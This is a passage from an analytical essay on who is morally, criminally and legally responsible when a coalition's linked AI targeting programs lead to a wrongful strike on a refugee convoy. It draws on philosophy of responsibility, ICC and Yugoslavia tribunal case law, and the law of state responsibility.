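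This kind of blame does not require anyone to have foreseen the particular event. In a chapter on civilian harm, Devitt (2022) calls an action reckless if a person can foresee harm but does nothing to prevent it, and negligent if the person does not consider the probable harm. An integrator who knows that AI systems often share errors, but skips a joint test to save time, is reckless. One who never considers shared errors is negligent, which is harder to excuse now that Kim and colleagues have published figures on them.

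Holland Michel is more sympathetic to developers. He argues that if they acted in good faith, nobody can blame them for failing to fix a problem that no one knew about. This is fair to people who tested thoroughly and still missed something. It is less fair to excuse people who missed a problem because they had not looked for it, such as the convoy's integrator, who checked only that summaries were delivered.

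The reply identifies a fault, but the fault may seem small compared with the deaths. Two coalitions could take the same shortcut, and one could kill the people in eight trucks while the other kills nobody. Many people would blame the first more, though both were equally careless and differed only in luck.

It may also be hard to find anyone who decided to accept the risk. A coalition could end up using unchecked flags for strikes without anyone having chosen to do so. An engineer might have connected a data feed to a map, and a colleague might later have connected the map to the planner. The decision to accept the combination can therefore be spread across many people. Testing may also lead to more civilian deaths if it delays a system that would kill fewer civilians than the method already in use. In that case, using the combination early might be justified, provided that those in charge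 had good evidence that it would kill fewer civilians.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

A military could instead decide beforehand who will answer for a system. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a conflict. They think a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for what autonomous machines do, and call this "blank check" responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, similarly argues that the military chain of command can determine who is responsible.

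This answers part of Sparrow's worry. A general who volunteers to take the blame has less reason to complain of unfairness than an officer who is blamed unexpectedly. The families would know whom to ask for an explanation. A general who expects to lose a career over a wrongful strike also has a strong reason to ask how the programs work before signing.

But agreeing to bear the consequences of something is different from being at fault for it. A parent who pays for a window that a child broke did not break it. Thompson also warns that officials can "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences. A general who does this and keeps the job gives the families little more than the name of someone who accepted responsibility.

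If three generals in a coalition each promised to accept blame for their own program, their promises would not cover the connections between the programs. If one person signed for all the programs without having authority over them all, that person would be accepting blame for things other people control. Sparrow objected to the same unfairness for people of lower rank.

### Can a group be to blame?

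Some philosophers think that a group can be responsible for an outcome even if none of its members is. Philip Pettit's "discursive dilemma" shows how a group can reach a decision that all its members oppose. Suppose the convoy coalition's software proposes a strike whenever a majority of the states' systems answers yes to each of three questions:

| | Are the trucks military? | Is the information recent? | Is the expected civilian harm acceptable? | Would this state strike? |
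|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| State B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| State C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every state would reject the strike, but the software proposes it because each question has a two-to-one majority. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, every yes in the table has a degree of responsibility of 1, since changing any one of them would have prevented the proposal. All three states therefore helped cause a strike they opposed.

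The example does not quite show that only the group is responsible. Whoever decided to count the answers question by question, instead of asking each state for its conclusion, could have worked out the danger with pen and paper. The states also agreed to use the rule, or failed to ask what it was.

Some coalitions also probably cannot be blamed as groups. The standard examples of groups that can be blamed are companies and states, which have lasting procedures for making and correcting decisions. Three states that have linked their software for one campaign may have no such procedure. In that case, the coalition is not an agent in addition to the three states and a contractor.

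Thompson thinks much of the debate over whether an organisation is a moral agent has little practical importance. People can fine an organisation or condemn its behaviour either way, and individuals will still have to carry out the reforms. He objects only to holding the organisation alone responsible, because its members are then either all equally to blame or all excused, and the engineer who warned about the missing check is judged the same as the manager who ignored the warning.

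### The integrator's share

Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) argue in *Integrators at war* that discussions of responsibility, which tend to focus on the people who build or use AI, overlook the people who fit it into existing military and political structures. They define these integrators broadly, to include project managers, lawyers and specialists in how people work with machines. They note that NATO's summary of its AI strategy refers throughout to developing and using AI, but mentions integration only in connection with whether systems can work together.

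Integrators tend to go unnoticed while they do their job well. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Integrators at War* (2025), people commonly blame "design faults" or "user error" when something goes wrong. Neither label fits the convoy strike well, because the programs met their specifications and the officer followed her orders.

The paper gives a recent example that involved no AI. Senior American officials discussed an upcoming operation in Yemen on the messaging app Signal and accidentally included a journalist, because one official's phone had stored a wrong number after an automatic contact suggestion. The encryption worked. Müller and colleagues believe that well-trained integrators would have noticed the danger beforehand. That is speculation, but the case shows that people can combine sound components into an unsafe arrangement.

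The paper is about decisions to go to war rather than targeting, but its argument fits the convoy at least as well. The integrator's engineers chose to multiply the two error rates, and they could have asked whether the errors might have a common cause without secret information from any of the states. They also knew that an officer would see the result. Their contribution was decisive, and their ignorance was easier to avoid than the officer's. They are therefore stronger candidates for blame than she is by Thompson's two criteria of causation and excuse.

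The integrators would argue in their defence that State B never told them about its analyst. That defence is weaker if they never asked, because finding out how each program's users normally check its output is a central part of an integrator's job. If they asked and State B gave an incomplete answer, much of the blame moves to State B.

Integrators may also lack the power to act on what they know. Müller and colleagues point out that senior users can overrule them, or dismiss them if they are outside consultants, and that differences in rank may discourage them from speaking up. An integrator who objected to the missing check and was overruled deserves much less blame than the person who overruled them. The integrator in the convoy case was a company, so investigators would have to look for the responsible people inside it and might face the problem of many hands again.

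Thompson proposes making particular people responsible for watching over how an organisation works and recommending changes to it. If they neglect this duty, everyone will know whom to blame, even for a disaster with many causes. He wants these overseers to be knowledgeable and independent, but admits that the two can conflict. The coalition's integrator had the knowledge but was hardly independent, because an overseer would have to examine the integrator's work too.

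### Could some gaps be tolerable or illusory?

The philosopher John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are tolerable. Matthias gives an example that most people would accept. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost, much as it does for other accidents through taxes and insurance.

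This seems fair because the people who pay for the lost vehicle belong to the society that chose to explore Mars. The families in the convoy did not choose the coalition's software and gained nothing from it. The coalition could compensate them and explain what happened, which would make the responsibility gap easier to accept. But if it treated such deaths as a normal result of using the software, it would be imposing that harm on people who had no part in the choice or its benefits.

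Even when several people deserve blame, their combined blame may also be too small for the harm. Thompson finds that the harm done by an organisation can exceed the sum of the failings of everyone at fault. In the convoy case, an inquiry might find a careless assumption, an incomplete briefing and a missing test. None of these is monstrous, and even together they may seem too slight for what happened to the families. This is probably more common than finding that nobody did anything wrong.

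Daniel Tigard argues that the supposed gaps in responsibility are illusory. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that Sparrow's argument is flawed and that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. Schieman thinks that people who let lethal robots loose are, in an obvious sense, responsible for what the robots do.

These critics have a good case against the idea that a machine's own choices can break the link to human responsibility, since nothing in the convoy software had wishes or values. But calling the software a tool does not identify who misused it. Someone who hits a passer-by with a hammer controls the whole action, whereas four organisations each made part of this tool and none had seen all of it. The critics' objection is therefore stronger against Sparrow's version of the gap than against the problem of many hands.

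### The moral crumple zone

Elish named the moral crumple zone after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person who takes the blame protects the technology and the reputation of its makers. The convoy officer is an obvious person to blame because her name is on the approval and few people have read the software that contains the assumption behind the 98 per cent.

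Devitt expects this to happen in armed forces that use AI. Militaries often attribute excessive civilian harm to "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make sound decisions. She adds "cooked" apples, good people whom the military has put in a position where they cannot decide well. She thinks society is likely to punish these operators after an incident, while those who create, deploy and maintain the systems may face little accountability. The operators may also suffer moral injury, lasting distress at having taken part in something they believe was wrong.

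Holland Michel sees a civilian precedent in the two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners. He writes that people were blamed, often because it was politically convenient, for not responding properly to technical failures that nobody had anticipated. But he also warns that nobody may face any real consequence. The aftermath of the Vincennes and Black Hawk shootdowns was closer to this second outcome. An armed force may have its own reasons to protect the officer nearest the weapon, so Devitt's prediction is more plausible for public opinion than for military discipline.

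Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the degree of responsibility qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility in general. If so, people hold someone more responsible when their action was decisive, which could help explain the crumple zone. The officer's approval was obviously decisive, but it would take an investigation to discover that the integrator's decision to multiply two error rates was equally decisive.

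Researchers could measure how people would divide blame among an operator, a commander and a developer, which a qualitative match does not show. They could describe the same strike to different groups and vary what each person in the story knew. As a complement, Devitt suggests adding questions about responsibility to the interviews that researchers already use to reconstruct how people made difficult decisions. These interviews could show whether operators feel responsible for choices the software largely made, or feel detached from choices that were their own.

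An inquiry can protect the officer from unfair blame without automatically excusing her. Devitt holds that poorly informed people are not blameworthy unless they themselves prevented better information from reaching them. The inquiry should therefore ask whether the officer ignored a briefing or dismissed a colleague's doubt. It should also ask whether she knew that the town was under bombardment that night, which would have given her reason to wonder who was in the trucks.

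## When is a commander criminally liable?

Under international criminal law, a court can convict a commander over an unlawful attack in two main ways. It can find that the commander personally committed a war crime, or that people under the commander's control committed one and the commander failed to prevent or punish it. A court would probably acquit the officer who approved the convoy strike and her superiors, but it might decide differently if they had known a little more about how the software worked.

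### The officer's state of mind

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Article 30 normally requires both intent and knowledge for a conviction. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the court declined in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga to extend this to people who foresee a risk of harm and accept it, so recklessness is not enough.

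The convoy officer believed that the trucks belonged to an enemy unit, so she did not intend to attack civilians. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller gives a similar example of a soldier who attacks a vehicle that he mistakes for an enemy tank, and he regards this as an accident, not a crime. A prosecutor could not rely on the separate crime of launching a clearly disproportionate attack either, because it requires knowledge that the attack will cause excessive civilian harm, and the officer expected none.

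The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a wider standard, based on Additional Protocol I, which punishes "wilful" attacks on civilians. In 2003 its trial judges convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. They held that wilfulness includes recklessness but not negligence. If a victim's status was in doubt, the prosecution had to show that a reasonable person in the circumstances could not have believed the victim was a combatant. The convoy officer would still have a good defence, because a reasonable person could have believed a summary that gave 98 per cent confidence. Her defence would be weaker if she had heard that families were leaving the town.

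The two standards also differ on whether anyone has to be hurt. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that the crime in Additional Protocol I requires death or serious injury, whereas the Rome Statute punishes the attack itself. If an officer knowingly fired at refugees and missed, she could be guilty only under the Rome Statute.

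Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, considered in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) whether a lower standard, accepting a foreseen risk, would make convictions possible for attacks that rely on AI. According to the institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, she concluded that even this standard would often not be met when people and machines choose targets together, partly because the technology changes the conditions in which people think and decide. In the convoy case, the software showed the officer almost no risk, so she can hardly have accepted a serious one.

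### When is it reckless to use an untested combination?

The commander who put the combined system into service may have known more than the officer on duty. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so a court would need evidence of which risk the commander knew about. The two standards might apply as follows:

| What the commander knew | Intent and knowledge under Article 30? | Recklessness? |
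|---|---|---|
| The programs sometimes make mistakes | No | No |
| Nobody had tested the programs together | No | Arguable, if a test was practical |
| The planner used unchecked flags in an area that families were fleeing | Probably not | Probably |
| The same arrangement had already hit refugees, and nobody had changed it | Arguable | Yes |

The hardest case is a commander who uses a combination of systems knowing that nobody has tested it. This commander knows that the risk is uncertain, but not that it is high. The defence could say that the commander had no particular reason to expect attacks on civilians. The prosecution could answer that the commander was willing to accept whatever the error rate turned out to be. The prosecution's case would be stronger if an engineer had asked for a joint test and the commander had refused it to save a week. It would be weaker if the commander had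 used the system only against warships far from civilian traffic.

Unpredictability alone does not prove recklessness. Chris Jenks, a law professor, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* that some unpredictability may be useful, because a predictable force is easier to fight. He also describes a pilot and an AI-controlled aircraft that each mistake a school for a command post. If their commander knows about both mistakes and sends them out again without changing anything, the next attack on a school is foreseeable, whichever of them carries it out.

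The issue is more complicated when a commander orders many strikes. If one strike in 1,000 is wrongful, as supposed earlier for the integrator, a commander who orders 10,000 can be more than 99.99 per cent sure that at least one will hit civilians. Article 30 covers someone who is aware that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events", so a prosecutor might argue that this commander had the required knowledge. But by the same argument, almost any general who fights a long air campaign would be guilty, since human analysts make mistakes too. Courts also try particular attacks, and in each one the commander could expect only a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting civilians by mistake.

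Israel's use of the Lavender system in Gaza raises the same question in a real case. In April 2024, +972 Magazine quoted a source as saying that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each target Lavender had marked, just to make sure the target was male. The Cove notes that the report relied on six unnamed intelligence officers and that the Israeli military called its figures baseless. If the account is accurate, and the staff knew that the system often made mistakes, a prosecutor would have better evidence of recklessness than in the convoy case, because the staff would have known how little they were checking.

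A person might also commit a crime by failing to stop an attack. The Asser Institute's *New publication failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes Bo's work on this question and gives the example of a weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead targets a bus full of civilians. In the convoy case, State B's analyst might recognise the refugees while the missile is in flight and warn an officer of State C, who could divert it but does nothing. According to Opinio Juris, that officer's liability would depend largely on whether the legal system treats failing to act as equivalent to acting. Treating them as equivalent appears to be limited to crimes defined by their result, which makes it harder to apply to the Rome Statute's rules on attacks.

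### Command responsibility without a guilty subordinate

Command responsibility makes a superior liable for subordinates' crimes. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, as quoted in *Prosecutor v. Bemba*, a military commander is liable if he or she knew or "should have known" about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them, or to refer them to the authorities. The commander must also have had effective control over the forces, meaning the practical ability to take such measures. Judges consider factors such as whether the forces obeyed the commander's orders and whether the commander could discipline or withdraw them.

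Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that command responsibility can cover autonomous weapons. A commander can withdraw such a weapon or limit where and when it operates, much as with soldiers. In their view, the weapon needs to commit only the outward part of the crime, such as attacking civilians, and does not need a guilty mind. They compare this to a soldier with an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity, who might escape punishment even though the superior could still be liable for not preventing the attack.

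Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, answers that commanders can also withdraw or restrict ordinary weapons, which nobody calls subordinates. She adds that people are excused only in exceptional cases, whereas no machine can form criminal intent. The doctrine also includes duties to punish subordinates and to hand them over to a prosecutor, and a commander can do neither with a machine. This is the better reading of the present law, because if a machine counted as a subordinate, a commander would have duties that nobody could perform.

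The doctrine still applies to the people who use the software. Suppose officers on State A's night shift learn that the flags are unchecked and that an earlier strike killed refugees, but they keep approving strikes because their superiors praise high totals. If the officers are committing war crimes, a colonel who hears about it and does nothing could be liable even without approving any strikes.

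In the original convoy case, the officer probably committed no crime, so her colonel had no crime to prevent. The ICC can convict a colonel who merely should have known about a crime, but usually only if prosecutors prove that a subordinate acted with intent and knowledge. A careless colonel whose officers are honest but badly informed is therefore hard to convict.

Effective control is harder to establish in a coalition, where State A's general may be able to ask State B's analysts for help but not discipline them. The integrator's managers are civilians, and their liability is harder to prove than a military commander's. Spadaro notes that the Rome Statute requires a civilian superior to have known about the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them.

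### The Bemba appeal and distant commanders

The ICC's most important decision on distant commanders concerned Jean-Pierre Bemba and did not involve AI. Bemba led a Congolese armed group whose troops committed murder, rape and pillage in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. Trial judges convicted him in 2016 as the troops' military commander, according to the ICC's *Non-Authoritative Summary of Appeal Judgment* (2018). In 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two.

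In its Bemba appeal judgment, the ICC (2018) held that a commander does not have to take every possible measure. Commanders may weigh the effect on their operations and choose the least disruptive measure that can reasonably be expected to work. Judges must identify, without hindsight, specific steps that a diligent commander would have taken. The majority found that the trial judges had paid too little attention to Bemba's difficulties as a "remote commander" whose troops were in a foreign country.

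This reasoning is contested. The two dissenting judges would have confirmed the conviction (ICC, 2018). A contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* thinks the majority set the bar "quite low". Amnesty International warns in *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* that commanders could use distance to avoid their duties, and notes that the trial judges did consider Bemba's location.

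Suppose State A's general, a thousand kilometres from the fighting, suspects that her officers are using flags from an ally, State B, for unlawful strikes. She asks State B to investigate how it produces the flags, and it investigates poorly. In Bemba's case, the majority held that a court should not blame a commander for a flawed inquiry unless the flaws were serious and correctable, and the commander knew of them and had the authority to correct them. The general has no authority to correct State B's inquiry, but she can order her own officers, from any distance, to stop acting on the flags. The judgment would therefore help her much less if she had gone on using State B's software than if she had failed to fix it.

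Bemba also argued that the usual signs of effective control may not suit multinational forces. The appeal judges noted this argument in a footnote but decided the case on other grounds, so the judgment does not settle who has effective control in a coalition.

### Can a commander still meet the "should have known" standard?

James Kraska thinks that AI weapons leave no gap in accountability, because a military commander is always directly and individually accountable for the weapons and methods the force uses. Spadaro explains that Kraska's idea of accountability includes administrative and other non-judicial measures as well as criminal responsibility.

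Jenks and Roff argue in *AI Enabled Weapons* that commanders cannot meet the "should have known" standard when AI systems carry out many tasks in the same operation. Jenks's symposium article describes an American exercise in which four AI algorithms, with new networks and command tools, helped cut the time between detecting a threat and responding from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, too little time for a commander to follow each step.

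Kraska's claim is largely compatible with that of Jenks and Roff, because a general can be accountable to superiors for a strike without being guilty of a crime. Kraska's position is more convincing for one country's armed forces than for a coalition, where there may be no commander accountable for the whole combined system. Jenks and Roff are right that a commander cannot watch every interaction between programs, but "impossible" is too strong if it also covers facts a commander can find out beforehand, such as whether anyone has tested the programs together. Article 28 concerns what a commander should have known about subordinates' crimes and does not require a commander to foresee everything that software might do.

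Jenks and Roff would judge commanders by whether they acted reasonably. For this to work, armies would have to teach officers when and where each system is safe to use, so that a commander's peers could judge the decision to use it. Jenks and Roff also propose "acquisition accountability", under which the people who reviewed and approved a system would be liable instead of the commander if they could have foreseen its violations.

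In the convoy case, this would work only if somebody had approved the combination. Each state's officials could say they had reviewed their own program and found its behaviour acceptable. Jenks accepts that nobody is criminally liable for the first accident if nobody could reasonably have foreseen what the system would do. He notes that the law already treats unforeseeable human mistakes this way.

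### Relying on an ally's recommendation

The duty to take feasible precautions still applies when the information comes from an ally. States generally understand "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time. An officer may rely on an ally's analysts if that is reasonable, since no headquarters can repeat all its partners' work. But the convoy officer did not know she was relying on an analyst who had never seen the flag.

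Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, compares trusting an algorithm without questioning it to ordering an attack based on an unverified report. The comparison is fair if the officer has time to ask questions. State C's planner proposed the four-minute window, but the officer did not have to accept it without question. If the trucks were still two hours from the front, she could have kept a drone over them while someone called State B. If they were about to reach a bridge that her troops were holding, she would have had time for much less checking.

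The Cove describes a similar problem for an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to act on a recommendation from a partner's software. The commander remains answerable under Australian law, whatever standard the partner built into the software. Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 requires AI to be used lawfully and with proportionate controls, but it contains no guidance on how a commander should assess such a recommendation.

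The article proposes that the operator read out the model's name, its confidence and the source of its data before the commander approves a strike. A legal officer would then ask whether the force has verified the target independently of the AI. These are one writer's suggestions, not Australian doctrine. The legal officer's question would have been more useful in the convoy case, because reading out "98 per cent" would not have revealed the faulty calculation behind it.

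Failing to take precautions is not in itself a crime under the Rome Statute, but it can be evidence of recklessness under a wider standard, and the state may still be responsible for it. Prosecutors have been reluctant to blame people for relying on bad information. After an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of a targeting error, a committee advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor not to pursue the crew or senior leaders, reasoning that another agency had given them the wrong information. An officer who relied on an ally in good faith could make a similar argument, although the committee's advice was not a court ruling and the agency was also American.

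### Developers, integrators and the first trials

Developers and integrators are even harder to convict than commanders. Rebecca Crootof writes in *War Torts* that programmers, designers and manufacturers could be directly responsible only to the extent that they wilfully contributed to a crime. An engineer who knowingly helped an army attack civilians could be guilty. The convoy's integrator was careless about how two errors might be related, which falls far short of wilful contribution. The Rome Statute's rule on assisting a crime is also narrow, because the person must act for the purpose of facilitating the crime.

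No court had tested these arguments by May 2025, when Bo (2025) wrote in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that there had been no prosecutions for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI-enabled targeting systems. Iran's legal action over the Minab school strike may not test the arguments either, because AI's role in that strike is unproven.

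Bo expects future cases to focus more on failures to supervise AI, and on whether people could foresee and understand its risks. She warns that courts may blame the nearest operator, making that person a "moral crumple zone". She borrows the term "forced error" for a mistake that earlier faults in a system made inevitable. The convoy officer's approval was close to a forced error, but the officer could still have made a phone call.

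### Discipline and relief of command

Armed forces can act against a commander without proving a war crime. A superior who has lost confidence in an officer can relieve them of command, often without proving any offence. State A could therefore remove the colonel who never asked how the coalition's software worked, even if no court could convict him of a war crime. American military law also makes dereliction of duty an offence, which includes neglect. A court-martial can therefore convict an officer for carelessness, but like any criminal court it needs proof beyond reasonable doubt.

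Filler thinks any accountability gap created by AI comes from a deliberate or negligent choice by institutions. US Navy practice partly supports him. He explains that the Navy can relieve a captain over a collision she had no direct part in, because a captain has to build a crew that acts responsibly without constant supervision. By the same reasoning, a general could lose her command for allowing a headquarters to use unchecked flags, even if she had never heard of them.

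But the low standard of proof also makes it easier to punish the wrong person. State A could relieve the convoy officer within a day, long before investigators had worked out where the 98 per cent came from, and treat the matter as closed. Armed forces may also treat their own people leniently or keep the results secret, as the Navy did after the Gettysburg shootdown. And State A can discipline only its own personnel, not the officials in State B who failed to mention the analyst or the company's engineers who multiplied the two error rates.

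## Which states and companies answer for harm caused by a coalition's systems?

A state can owe reparation for an unlawful strike even if no individual is guilty of a crime. In the convoy case, the strongest claims would be against State A, whose officer approved the attack, and State C, whose missile hit the trucks. State B and the integrator also contributed to the mistake, but both would be harder to hold liable under current law.

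### Conduct of a state's own forces

The standard statement of the rules on state responsibility is a set of articles adopted by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. Courts widely treat the articles as a guide to customary law, although they are not a treaty. A claim against a state has to show that the conduct is legally attributable to that state and that it breached one of the state's international obligations.

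Under Article 4, whatever a state's organs, including its armed forces, do in an official capacity counts as the state's own conduct. Article 7 extends this to soldiers who exceed their authority or disobey orders. Attribution is therefore fairly easy for States A and C. State A's officer approved the strike, and State C's forces either launched the missile or had set their battery to launch on her approval. Attribution here doesn't depend on whether the software was an agent, because people in both armed forces chose to act on its output.

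A breach is harder to show. The families' lawyers would have to prove that a state failed to take feasible precautions, a duty that planners share with the officer. If the officer did all she could in four minutes, but the planners who designed her job never asked where the flags came from, State A could still be in breach because of the planners' failure.

State A might argue that nobody could have foreseen how the combined system would behave. Article 23 excuses a state if an unforeseen event beyond its control made it "materially impossible" to comply, but not if the state had accepted the risk of that event. The officer could have declined to approve the strike, so this defence would almost certainly fail.

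### Lending forces and giving aid

State C might instead claim that it had lent its missile battery to State A. Under Article 6, if one state places an organ at another's disposal, the organ's conduct is attributed only to the receiving state. The International Law Commission's commentary gives the example of a British consul who was temporarily in charge of the French consulate in Persia and lost some papers. An arbitrator held that Britain was not responsible for his negligence in that role.

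The receiving state must have exclusive direction and control, which ordinary cooperation between allies does not give it. State C kept its own planner and chain of command, so its battery was not on loan in this sense. Under the commentary, the conduct of an organ acting on the joint instructions of two states is attributable to both. That rule better fits a battery that fires when State A approves and State C's rules allow it.

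State B supplied information rather than forces, so the relevant rule is Article 16, on aid or assistance. An assisting state is responsible only if it knows the circumstances that make the other state's conduct wrongful, intends its help to facilitate that conduct, and would itself break the law by doing the same thing. The help must contribute significantly to the conduct but need not be essential to it.

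State B would probably not be responsible under Article 16. Its flag was decisive, but it meant to help its allies hit enemy units and did not know they were using unchecked flags for strikes. The commentary explains that states giving aid should not have to bear the risk that the recipient will misuse it. This is reasonable for financial aid, but less so for software that is safe only if the recipient runs a check the supplier has not mentioned.

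The families could also cite an older case against State B. In 1946, British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Albania responsible because it knew or should have known about the mines and did not warn the ships. Yugoslavia had apparently laid them, but nobody suggested that this reduced Albania's responsibility. State B's silence about its analyst looks similar. However, Albania had a duty to warn ships passing through its own waters, and the families would have to show that State B had a comparable duty. They could point to the Geneva Conventions, which require states to "ensure respect" for the law, but governments disagree about whether this covers the conduct of allies.

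If State B learned what had happened in a first wrongful strike and kept sending unchecked flags, it could no longer plead ignorance, although a court might still doubt that it intended to facilitate unlawful attacks.

### Several states and one injury

Under Article 47, when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state can bring a claim against each of them, and none can reduce its own responsibility by pointing to the others. If the damage in the convoy case came to $12 million, the families' state could claim against both A and C but could not collect more than $12 million in total.

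The articles do not settle whether State A alone would have to pay the full amount. Nauru sued Australia over damage to its phosphate lands, which Australia had administered on behalf of itself, Britain and New Zealand. The ICJ allowed the case to proceed against Australia alone but left open how much of the compensation Australia would owe. Australia then agreed to pay a sum equal to Nauru's full claim, and the other two governments later contributed.

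Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues (2020), in *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*, propose clearer rules for cases in which several states contribute to an injury that cannot be divided between them. The convoy deaths are such an injury, because no state's contribution alone would have caused them. Under the principles, each responsible state owes full reparation unless its contribution was negligible, and a state that pays can recover money from the others. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Presentation of the Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility at the United Nations* (2019), the aim is to help injured people who may struggle to prove how much damage each state did.

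The principles would make the biggest difference to State B:

| State | Part in the strike | Under the 2001 articles | Under the 2020 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Approved it | Responsible if its officer or planners neglected feasible precautions | The same, and liable for full reparation |
| B | Supplied the flag | Probably not responsible, because it lacked knowledge and intent | Possibly responsible, if it should have known how its allies used the flags |
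| C | Fired the missile | Responsible if its own forces neglected feasible precautions | The same, and liable for full reparation |

Under the principles, a state that gives aid meets the knowledge requirement if it "should have known" the circumstances. The same standard applies when states act in concert, meaning that each takes part in a course of conduct to achieve agreed goals, as in most military coalitions.

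This standard would give allies a reason to ask how their partners use shared software. But a state that might owe full reparation for an ally's strike could decide to share less and withhold information that would have protected civilians. Legal scholars wrote the principles, which do not bind any court. Nollkaemper and colleagues also choose not to separate existing law from what they would like the law to become. *On the Benefit of Reinventing the Wheel (2020)*, which examines their principle on single wrongful acts, argues that the principles make the law more complex than it already is.

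States have sometimes agreed in advance how to divide the cost of compensation. Under the convention on damage caused by space objects, if two states' objects collide and injure a third state, that state can claim full compensation from either of them. The two then divide the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish who was at fault. NATO's 1951 agreement on the status of forces also divides the cost of some claims equally if nobody can tell whose forces did the damage, but this does not apply to war damage in hostilities covered by the North Atlantic Treaty.

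### When the coalition is NATO

The convoy coalition is an arrangement among three states and has no legal existence of its own. NATO is an international organisation, and a separate set of articles from 2011 covers international organisations. When a state lends troops to an organisation, their conduct is attributable to the organisation if it has effective control over that conduct. In many UN operations, states hand over operational control but keep the power to recruit, train and discipline their soldiers. Nollkaemper and colleagues conclude that a peacekeeper's conduct may then be attributable to both the organisation and the state.

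Suppose officers at a NATO headquarters use the alliance's version of Maven to nominate a target, and a member state's aircraft attacks it. By the same reasoning, both NATO and the member state could be responsible. But victims would find it hard to sue NATO, because only states can be parties to cases at the ICJ and international organisations usually have immunity in national courts. When Yugoslavia challenged NATO's 1999 bombing campaign at the ICJ, it had to sue individual members, and the court dismissed the cases without deciding whether the bombing was lawful. NATO's responsibility is therefore of little use to victims unless the member states also answer for the strike or pay compensation voluntarily.

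### Who reviews a combination that no state bought?

States also have duties before they use a system. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not specify how to carry out this review, and states do not have to publish the result. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

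State C had presumably reviewed its missile. State A might have reviewed its classifier, or decided that image recognition software was not a weapon. The coalition had combined the systems without any state buying them as a single product, so the combination might not have been on anyone's list for review.

However, the duty covers adopting a method of warfare as well as acquiring a weapon. A state that starts choosing targets with linked programs has arguably adopted a new method. On this reading, States A and C each had to review the whole combination, at least for the ways their own forces would use it, and could not leave this to the integrator. A government could argue that decision support is ordinary headquarters software, and the protocol leaves room for this because it does not define "means or method of warfare". But the argument is weak when the approving officer knows almost nothing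 about the target beyond the software's description.

Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* considers such earlier failures as well as wrongful use. According to the Asser Institute's summary, it covers a state's responsibility for failing to ensure that the AI systems it develops or acquires comply with international law. If State A had a duty to review the combination and did not, that failure would itself be a breach. To win compensation for the deaths, however, the families' state would also have to show that a proper review could have prevented them. A review of only the four developers' test reports would not have done so, because it would have found nothing wrong.

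Software updates raise a further question, because a review applies to the system as it was at the time. The ICRC's 2006 guidance on weapons reviews calls for a new one when a modification alters a weapon's function. Applied to a combined system, that might mean:

| Change | New review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New colours on the display | Probably not | The programs propose the same targets |
| A classifier version with more false alarms | Probably | The risk to civilians has changed |
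| A new partner's data | Probably | Targets may depend on information gathered under different rules |
| Removal of the analyst's check | Yes, on a sensible reading | The flag now supports strikes without a safeguard |
| Months of accumulated memory | Unclear | No single event prompts a review |

Richard and colleagues note that an agent's behaviour can also change through its instructions or operating policies while the underlying model stays the same. A rule requiring review of each new model version would miss such changes, but reviewing every change would be unworkable. If the combination changes every ten days, as in the earlier example of six programs, a six-week legal review would be about four changes out of date by the end. The lawyers would have to approve a range of permitted changes, and someone would have to notice when the system went outside it.

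### When a new partner joins

Richard and colleagues describe what happens when another country's system joins a coalition's orchestration layer. The new system brings its own rules of engagement, classification rules and chain of authorisation. The engineers see this as an integration task, but it also changes who exchanges information with whom, and in the example no national authority has a say in that change. The certified list of components is immediately out of date, and that list had also set the limits of what each nation was answerable for.

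Suppose State D joins the convoy coalition and connects a program that identifies enemy supply vehicles from intercepted phone calls. State D's analysts need less evidence to label a vehicle hostile than State A's do, and its secrecy rules forbid them to explain how they reached a conclusion. State A's officer now receives more complete summaries, and everyone in the coalition sees the same ones, but she is less able to check what they are based on. Her approvals now depend on State D's standard of evidence, which nobody in State A has decided to accept.

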